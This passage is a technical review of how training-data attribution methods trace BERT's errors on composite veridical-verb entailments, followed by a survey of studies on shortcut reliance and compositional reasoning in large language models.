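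Agreement between the neighbours' labels and the prediction is weak evidence of a similarity-based shortcut. Training moves pairs with the same label closer together in the last layer, whatever cue the network uses to predict the label. A composite that BERT labels entailment should therefore have mostly entailed neighbours even if BERT used a rule. Other features that the neighbours share with the composite, such as the verb or the clause, are more informative.

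### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training pair without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). With the signs arranged so that a positive score means support for the prediction, the influence of training pair *i* on a test pair is

influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

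Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training pair. For each weight in the network, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient g_test is defined the same way for the test pair, with the loss calculated for the label the network predicted. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change to the weights that lowers the loss on one pair usually lowers it on the other.

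H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse shrinks the contribution of directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights in those directions would raise the loss on the other training pairs more. Suppose a network has two weights, both gradients are (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The influence is then 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second weight.

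The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For BERT it would take up about 12 petabytes, according to Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. Researchers therefore use approximations:

- LiSSA never builds the table. It estimates H⁻¹g directly by a long series of small corrections, each calculated from a few training examples.
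- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller tables. A refined version is called EK-FAC.
- Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and just multiplies the two gradients.
- Any of these can use only some of the layers, or compressed gradients.

If you compute influence using only the final layer and leave out the Hessian, the result is close to a nearest-neighbour search. The gradient for a pair is then the pair's vector multiplied by the network's error on it, so the influence of a training pair on a test pair is the similarity of their vectors multiplied by the two errors.

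The formula is guaranteed to work only if the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. BERT doesn't meet either condition, so its influence scores need a separate check.

The formula also considers one training pair at a time, so when many pairs have the same effect, each can look unimportant even though together they determine what the model learns. Suppose a single weight *w* represents the association between "remember" and entailment, and 900 training pairs each push it towards 1, while a small penalty pulls it towards 0. Minimising 900(1 − *w*)² + *w*² gives *w* = 900/901, or about 0.999. Removing one pair lowers *w* by about 0.000001. Adding up 900 such effects gives about 0.001, but removing all 900 pairs lowers *w* by about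 0.999, to 0.

### Word overlap and negation among influential examples

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied influence functions to entailment. The researchers trained BERT as a two-label classifier on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, then traced its predictions on 30 HANS examples back to the training data. HANS is a test set designed to detect models that rely on shared words. They used LiSSA and added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. To save time, they trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers, but each test pair still took about ten minutes.

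They first checked the scores by retraining. Removing the tenth of the training set that most supported a prediction lowered BERT's confidence in it by 11.6% on average. Removing a random tenth raised it by 0.1%.

BERT correctly labelled the test pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager" as entailment. Han and colleagues list the four training pairs that most supported this prediction, and none involves a switch between passive and active voice. One has the phrase "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Like the test pair, these training pairs have a high overlap between premise and hypothesis, so BERT may have reached the right answer by counting shared words.

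To test whether a prediction relies on word overlap, Han and colleagues plotted every training pair's influence on the prediction against the pair's word overlap. The plot for a typical HANS example is U-shaped because the pairs that most strongly support the prediction and those that most strongly oppose it both tend to have high overlap. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to each plot and used the coefficient on the squared term as a score. A large positive score means that high overlap is concentrated among the most influential pairs, and a score of zero means that overlap is irrelevant.

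The average score for word overlap was 0.00328 for HANS examples that BERT labelled entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled non-entailment. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it was 0.00065. Han and colleagues conclude that BERT still recognises the overlap when it answers non-entailment. But a score that is nearly the same for both answers can't explain why BERT chose one over the other.

They then took the entailed HANS examples and negated the hypothesis, changing "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor", for example. The average scores, multiplied by 1,000, were:

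| Test pairs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| With negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Training pairs containing negations went from among the least influential to among the more influential. Han and colleagues interpret this as competition between two shortcuts. The result for negation is persuasive because the test pairs changed so little. The drop for overlap is harder to interpret, since the edit also reduced the overlap. In the example about the lawyers, three of the seven words in the new hypothesis are not in the premise.

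Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. An influential pair has many features, and any of them could be responsible for its influence. In the composite experiment, every verb inference has an embedding verb and a hypothesis that repeats part of the premise. If verb inferences were influential, you still wouldn't know which feature mattered.

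Detecting shortcuts by tracing predictions to training examples depends on accurate influence scores. For HANS examples that BERT wrongly labelled entailment, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues measured the average word overlap in the ten most influential training pairs. With standard influence functions, it was 0.44, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs. Training pairs with a high loss have large gradients, so they tend to rank as the most influential for every test pair. When the researchers compared only the directions of the gradients, the overlap rose to 0.56, about the same as for nearest neighbours (0.57).

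### Highlighting words in the training examples

A reader given a list of influential pairs must still work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) automate part of this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They first find influential training examples, then measure how much each word contributes to its example's influence. One way to measure this is to take the gradient of the influence score with respect to the word's input vector. They call the combination training-feature attribution.

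On HANS, a method succeeded if the training word it ranked highest appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis of its training pair. The test used 1,000 examples with high word overlap, and the analysis again covered cases where BERT wrongly answered entailment. Versions that found training examples by nearest neighbours succeeded 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 38% to 40% for versions based on influence functions and 17% for random choice.

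This test checks whether a method can recover a shortcut the researchers already knew about. A small user study came closer to real discovery by asking nine graduate students to identify words that the researchers had planted in film reviews as false clues to the label. The students identified 3.7% from influential reviews alone, 31.6% from highlighted words in the test reviews, and 47.0% from highlighted words in influential training reviews. All these methods need test examples on which the shortcut causes errors, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the biggest caveat to their approach.

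The composites that BERT gets wrong already provide such examples. For the composite about the cat and the muddy boy, you could check whether the highlighted word in the influential verb inferences is "remembered" or "cat". "Remembered" would suggest that BERT uses a rule about the verb, while "cat" would suggest that it also relies on resemblance to particular training pairs.

### Whether a simple similarity search does as well

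The 2021 comparison also tested the methods by retraining. The researchers removed the highest-ranked training pairs for 50 test pairs and measured the change in the probability of the label that BERT had originally predicted. These are the results for MultiNLI, with 10,000 training pairs:

| Pairs chosen by | Removing 50 | Removing 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours (dot product) | −0.11 | −0.27 |
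| Influence functions | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.02 | −0.45 |

Nearest neighbours identify the more important training pairs when you remove only 50, but the gradient methods do better when you remove 500. Including the Hessian makes little difference. Similarity search took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to score one test example, while influence functions over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes.

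Results from newer language models are mixed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. BM25, a common word-matching formula that gives more weight to rare words, worked well throughout. Similarity between internal vectors worked badly, unlike in the BERT experiments. One possible reason is that a classifier's final vector is trained to separate a few labels, whereas a language model's is trained to predict the next word.

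The gradient methods found a smaller share of the right documents when more documents repeated the same fact, as the example with 900 pairs would suggest. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which uses compressed gradients.

Yu and colleagues also found that the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanishes for anything the network has learned well, because it contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct answer. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which removes this factor. On a separate set of real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 40% after this change, compared with 8% before it. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they also scored each document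 by only its ten highest-scoring words or word pieces.

The same problem could affect the composites, because BERT learns the verb inferences better than the embedded ones. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 for a typical verb inference and 0.9 for an embedded one, the usual loss shrinks the first gradient a hundred times more than the second. The verb inferences could look unimportant just because BERT has learned them well.

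Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influential training examples contain the feature that matters. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a given construction, and kept the test sentences that only the model trained on all the data got right. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the construction, compared with at most 30% for reflexives like "himself". Many of the influential sentences without the construction were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Word matching found the right construction every time for reflexives, tied with the best influence method for one other construction, and did worse in the remaining cases.

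Word matching has an advantage when the responsible documents share distinctive words with the question. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed that advantage by consistently changing the labels in the training data, and the attribution methods then outperformed both BM25 and similarity between internal vectors.

The methods also pick out different examples. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on a model with one billion parameters and found that only 11% of the top 100 documents were the same. EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs to rank 100,000 documents for one prompt, so they suggest using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them. Schoenegger and Roth (*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, 2026) compared 12 methods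 and also found low agreement between those based on gradients, internal vectors and shared words.

Some methods are more accurate and others need less computation, but no single method yet offers both. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the training process, and predicts almost exactly how a model's outputs change with its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because it doesn't scale well to many test examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a compression method that makes gradient-based attribution possible for models with 70 billion parameters.

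Searching the training examples by shared words would probably be misleading for the composites. As the word count for the cat and the muddy boy showed, this search would favour the embedded inference, whose label is the opposite of BERT's usual answer.

### A tracing protocol for composites

No published study appears to trace the composite errors to training examples. The work on HANS comes closest, but it concerns word overlap. Such a study would take fairly little compute, since the training set is small and BERT is quick to retrain.

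You would first train BERT on the SICK basic inferences and collect composites from the failing cell that the model labels as entailment, say ten for each of the 15 veridical verbs. You would then rank the training pairs for each composite by distance between final vectors and by influence, computed with the log-odds loss or by comparing only the directions of the gradients. If running time grows in proportion to the training set, Han and colleagues' method would take about 28 minutes per composite, or 70 hours for all 150, on a single GPU of the kind they used.

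The obvious measure is the share of verb inferences among the 100 most influential pairs, but verb inferences already make up 30 of every 31 training pairs. A random selection of 100 would contain about 97 of them. Narrower groups are more informative. For the composite with "remember" and the cat, they are:

| Training pairs | Number | Share of the training set (%) | A much higher share among influential pairs would suggest |
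|---|---|---|---|
| All verb inferences | 30,000 | 96.8 | (no room for a much higher share) |
| Verb inferences labelled entailment | 15,000 | 48.4 | reliance on veridical verbs in general |
| Verb inferences with "remember" | 1,000 | 3.2 | reliance on this verb |
| Verb inferences with the cat clause | 30 | 0.1 | resemblance to particular premises |

The numbers include the tenth that Yanaka and colleagues held back for validation, and are based on the assumption that no two embedded inferences have the same premise. On the Boolean set, verb inferences are only two thirds of the training pairs, so the broad measure is more useful there.

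Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a training example's influence on a minimally different test sentence from its influence on the original, which cancels out whatever the two sentences have in common. As a further control here, you could subtract each training pair's influence on the same composite with "hoped" in place of "remembered". The pairs that still rank highly would be those that matter because of the verb.

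The next step is to remove the most influential pairs, retrain BERT, and record the probability of entailment for the composites. The control should be a model retrained after removing the same number of random pairs, with the same mix of verbs and labels. Removing 100 pairs may change nothing even if BERT relies on them, because it can learn the same verb from many other pairs. Further runs should therefore remove larger groups, up to all the verb inferences with "remember".

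If BERT then stops answering entailment for composites with "remember", you would need to check the composites where entailment is correct. A similar drop there would mean that BERT had used the verb inferences for both kinds of composite. The drop wouldn't prove that BERT had ignored the hypothesis, since a network that chained the two steps would also need to have learned that "remember" is veridical. If the answers don't change, BERT may be relying on similar verbs or on what it learned about "remember" before this training.

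Relabelling is a better way to test whether BERT learned a rule about the verb or memorized particular pairs. For each veridical verb, you would relabel a random 100 of its 1,000 verb inferences as non-entailment. The verb would still appear with the entailment label 90% of the time. About 750 of the 7,500 composites in the failing cell would then have the same premise as a relabelled pair. BERT should predict non-entailment more often for these composites than for the rest if it relies on memorized pairs, and about equally often for both groups if it follows a rule about the verb.

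Both groups come from the same trained network, so random differences between training runs can't explain a gap between them, but you would still repeat the experiment several times to see how much the gap varies. You would also have to check that BERT had learned the changed labels. If it still labelled those training pairs as entailment, you couldn't conclude anything from the lack of a gap about how it uses remembered pairs.

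## The same question for large generative language models

The relabelling experiment needs a training set small enough to list and edit, but large generative language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They also answer questions in words instead of choosing among fixed labels.

Nobody knows for certain which combinations are new to a large generative language model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer by first working out the year, or because it had often seen her name near "United States" in training. They therefore drop test questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in training. A similar filter would hardly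 work for composites, because "know" occurs with every sort of clause and the SICK pairs have been online for over a decade.

A generative model can also write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought, before it gives a label. Given "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left", it can first write "So Ann or Bob left, but it may have been Ann". This conclusion then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the network no longer has to carry it in its internal vectors.

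You can also prompt the model with a question instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). The model then can't learn to associate "remember" with entailment from the 30,000 verb inferences, so any shortcut must come from its earlier training or from the prompt.

### Facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used a design close to the 2021 one, training models on single facts and testing them on questions that combine two. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published.

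For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-step questions were used as the test. All four models had learned the single facts. They did well on the test when they could first write out the intermediate fact, such as that Russ is married to Hay, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

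BERT needed composites from only four verbs to get every SICK composite right, whereas 450 demonstrations made no difference here. One important difference is that a composite contains both sentences the network has to compare. "Russ's spouse" includes neither Hay nor Showing, so the model has to retrieve one fact from its weights and use it to look up another. Another difference is that BERT scored far below chance because the verb pointed to the wrong label, while nothing in these questions points to a particular wrong city.

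Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It could also answer some when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the fact that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions. It would have scored roughly 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, so it did so in about a third of those cases.

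Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. The developers haven't published the sizes of these models:

| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
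| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt. They carry no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without them, the two-step scores were 17% and 46%, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

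Greenblatt also put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt. With the tables and the problem repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 got all the two-step and three-step questions right without writing any steps. Composites are more like this condition than like recalling stored facts, since the premise and hypothesis are both in the prompt. That is a reason to expect current models to do well on composites, but a test is still needed.

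### Chains of unfamiliar length

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base (about 250 million parameters) and GPT-4o-mini on syllogisms with invented words. Each problem has about 40 statements, such as "All a are b" or "Some a are not b", and a conclusion that follows from a few of them. In one task, the model has to pick out exactly the statements needed for the proof. In the other, it has to supply a statement for a proof by contradiction.

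They then removed either the five shortest or the five longest chains of "All" statements from training, for each type of syllogism. They call success on the missing short chains "compositionality" and success on the missing long chains "recursiveness". The first term is easy to misread, because this test doesn't hold out a new combination of familiar parts, as the 2021 experiment did. It checks whether a model that has learned long chains can also handle shorter ones. The accuracies, in percent, were:

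| Chains in the test | Such lengths in training? | T5, selection | GPT, selection | T5, contradiction | GPT, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | yes | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| short | no | 84 | 76 | 67 | 85 |
| long | yes | 79 | 83 | 76 | 88 |
| long | no | 80 | 82 | 71 | 86 |

Leaving the short chains out of training lowers scores by 13 to 32 points, while leaving out the long ones lowers them by at most 5. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models lack true compositionality. But the second and fourth rows are nearly the same, so the models aren't clearly worse at unfamiliar short chains than at unfamiliar long ones. The drops differ mainly because long chains remain hard even with training. The drop on short chains is still odd, since a person who can follow a long chain can follow part of it. Similarly, the BERT model that Yanaka and colleagues trained only on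 quantifier sentences at depth 3 performed at chance at depth 1.

Some of the errors seem to come from matching whole proofs by resemblance. Three types of syllogism have a conclusion of the form "Some b are not c", and the models sometimes began the wrong type of proof and completed it with a statement that wasn't in the problem. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues examined the models' wrong selections of statements, excluding those that merely added unneeded ones. On unfamiliar short chains, just 25% of these selections by T5 and 31% by GPT-4o-mini used only statements from the problem.

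### Reinforcement learning and reusable steps

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches steps a model can reuse. Their problems apply several functions in sequence to a string of letters, and the model writes out its reasoning.

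In one experiment, they trained a model on problems with two and three functions and tested it on both familiar and new combinations:

| Training | Familiar, two functions (%) | Familiar, three (%) | New, two (%) | New, three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 91 | 83 | 30 | 22 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 99 | 98 | 67 | 55 |

After training on worked solutions alone, the model does three times as well on familiar pairs of functions as on new ones. You'd expect this gap if it relied heavily on matching problems to ones it had seen. Reinforcement learning more than doubles its accuracy on new combinations.

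The choice of problems for reinforcement learning also matters. Kong and colleagues started with a model that had been trained on worked three-function solutions and scored 4.8% on new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. They argue that reinforcement learning breaks worked solutions into separate steps that the model can recombine.

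Memorised combinations can't easily explain these gains, because the test combinations appeared in neither stage of training. But reinforcement learning also gave the model more problems to practise on, and it helped most when those problems used combinations missing from the worked solutions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing more combinations rather than from the method itself. The model also still got 45% of the new three-function problems wrong, so it couldn't reliably combine whatever steps it had learned.

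He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry with operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], while a combined problem requires a series of insertions and deletions. They trained Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of problem or the other. Training on single-step problems gave little or no improvement on combined problems, but training on combined problems improved performance on both kinds.

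This is close to training on basic inferences and testing on composites, and the models failed even though they could write out their steps. However, He and colleagues used long problems, training on lengths of 5 to 10 and testing on lengths up to 30, and they attribute part of the asymmetry to accumulating errors. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve a 20-step problem only 36% of the time, but a two-step problem 90%. Their results therefore don't predict that a model would fail on composites.

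Passing a test on new combinations may not show much either. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven small transformers, with 1 to 88 million parameters, to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test but only 55.3% of TranSGrid, a set of puzzles in which the moves partly cancel or hide one another's effects. Solution length explains only part of the gap, because the model solved just 54% of TranSGrid puzzles with reference solutions of 5 to 8 moves, well within the training range. It solved 15.8% of those with 9 to 12 moves.

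The gap almost disappeared when Qi and colleagues limited the interactions between moves, or when they supplied every move except the last. Composites are easy in both respects, because the two labels combine only through AND and the sentence shows which two inferences to draw. The networks in this experiment weren't language models, so the percentages don't transfer to them. But a language model could get every composite right and still have trouble when the steps interact more or when it has to work out the steps itself.

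### Familiar and believable hypotheses

Prompted models have their own entailment shortcuts, some of which depend on the hypothesis rather than the premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked each model whether a hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas", was true, false or unknown. They then paired it with a premise that shouldn't entail it, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer that the premise entailed the hypothesis if they had called the hypothesis true. All three models are now several generations old.

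McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. It is related to the similarity-based shortcut, but the similarity is to statements from general training rather than to labelled pairs. The 2021 composites would barely detect it, because sentences like "Bob left" or "A kid was playing a guitar" aren't generally known to be true or false.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes working around the bias by replacing the premise with versions that the model already rates as true. If a true premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true, so the model's rating of the hypothesis becomes useful evidence. The method improved the accuracy of two models and made them less sensitive to the bias.

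Word frequency offers another cue. "Whisper" entails "talk", and general words like "talk" are usually more common than specific ones, so a model can often guess the direction of an entailment by checking which verb is more frequent. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split a test set into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that go against it. They scored four models before and after fine-tuning on entailment data, using the area under the curve, which summarises performance across confidence thresholds:

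| Model | Fits, before | Against, before | Fits, after | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 1 to 18 points on pairs where the frequency cue gives the right answer, but changed them by less than 3 points on the others. The three smaller models made nearly all of their apparent progress in entailment on the first kind of pair. The largest model gained almost nothing on either kind.

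The old overlap cue also persists in large language models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists high word overlap and high similarity of meaning between premise and hypothesis among the features that push language models towards entailment. Both are forms of resemblance within one pair rather than between a new pair and a training pair.

Belief can interfere with formal logic too. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms like this. They report these accuracies, in percent, for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B (32 and 14 billion parameters):

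| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5, direct answer | Qwen2.5, written reasoning | Qwen3, direct answer | Qwen3, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| valid | false | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| invalid | true | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| invalid | false | 98.0 | 100 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

A model that judged only whether the conclusion was true would score 0% in the middle two rows. Both models score well above 50% there even when answering directly, so the conclusion's truth influences their answers but doesn't fully determine them. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering removes most of this bias.

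Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. They took the average difference between a model's vectors when it answered "valid" and when it answered "invalid", and did the same for "true" and "false". The directions of these two differences were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was close to zero for two control concepts. Adding the "true" direction to the vectors could change a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". These results are better evidence of a mechanism than accuracies alone, but nobody has done the equivalent analysis for BERT and the veridical verbs.

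The effect of belief varies greatly between models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models with 1 to 671 billion parameters. Twelve did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The average difference was 10.8 points, but it was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the worst. These figures are hard to interpret because half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable. A model that rejects valid nonsense arguments therefore appears to have a belief bias, even though it can't have prior beliefs about their conclusions.

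### Unfinished actions

If a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that the carpenter built one, because the work may have stopped halfway. But if athletes were running, then they ran. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested this difference with 100 verbs of each kind. The correct label is neutral for "build" and entailment for "run", and chance is 33.3%. The models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, as their names indicate. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

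| Model | "Build" verbs, direct | "Build" verbs, step by step | "Run" verbs, direct | "Run" verbs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 67 | 98 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 41 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 97 | 97 | 37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2 | 85 | 100 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0 | 40 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 98 | 100 | 15 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3 | 38 | 100 | 97 |

When they don't write out their reasoning, six of the seven models score far below chance on one kind of verb and almost perfectly on the other, much as BERT did on the composites. A model that always treated "was doing" as entailing "did" would get the same scores.

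Ma and Miyao attribute this to an expectation that people reach their goals. Word overlap could also explain it, since each hypothesis repeats nearly all of its premise. The expectation probably contributes, because accuracy depended on the type of goal. When the premise added an interruption, such as a storm destroying the gazebo's frame, the models scored 28 points higher on verbs of motion like "cross" than on verbs of creation like "build". Without the interruption, the gap was about 7 points.

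Asking for step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy on verbs like "build" but lowers it on verbs like "run", where some models' answers began to include made-up interruptions. Averaged over the two kinds of verb, accuracy rises by 2.5 to 17 points for six models and falls by 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the improvement on "build" therefore comes from models answering "entailment" less often in general. Written reasoning worked far better on Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms, where it raised the low scores and lowered the high ones by at most 2 points.

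Model size makes a large difference. Ma and Miyao also tested Qwen2.5 in five sizes without step-by-step reasoning. The version with 1.5 billion parameters answered "entailment" for every "build" verb, while the one with 32 billion got 91% of them right. Results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current ones. The official labels come from linguistic theory, and Ma and Miyao didn't collect people's answers. People might also tend to assume completion, as they tended to accept clauses after "think" and "believe" as true.

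### Veridical verbs in current models

No published study appears to have tested veridical composites on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), which covers ten models and 18 verb phrases, including "think", "was told" and "seriously doubt". For example, a user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer shouldn't depend on whether X is true, but for some phrases the models were up to 50 points more accurate when X was true, and for others up to 14 points less accurate. However, these questions are about the user's belief rather than whether X follows, and they involve no second inference.

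The BERT result can't fill this gap. BERT based its answers on the verb after training on thousands of pairs in which the verb determined the label, and a prompted model has had no such training. Fu and Frank's Llama-2-7B result can't fill it either, because they fine-tuned the model as a classifier on a different set of verbs.

A test for current models would have to separate the verb shortcut from the familiar-hypothesis bias. You could use the premise "Someone knows that Paris or Rome is the capital of France" with two different hypotheses:

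| Strategy | "Paris is the capital of France" | "Rome is the capital of France" |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining both steps | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| Verb only | entailment | entailment |
| Familiar hypothesis | entailment | non-entailment |

The instructions would have to tell the model to use only the premise, because it could otherwise accept the first hypothesis from general knowledge of geography. You would ask each question with and without written reasoning. You could also fine-tune the model on the basic inferences alone and repeat the test, to see whether training data that lacks the same combination can still produce the verb shortcut in a much stronger model.
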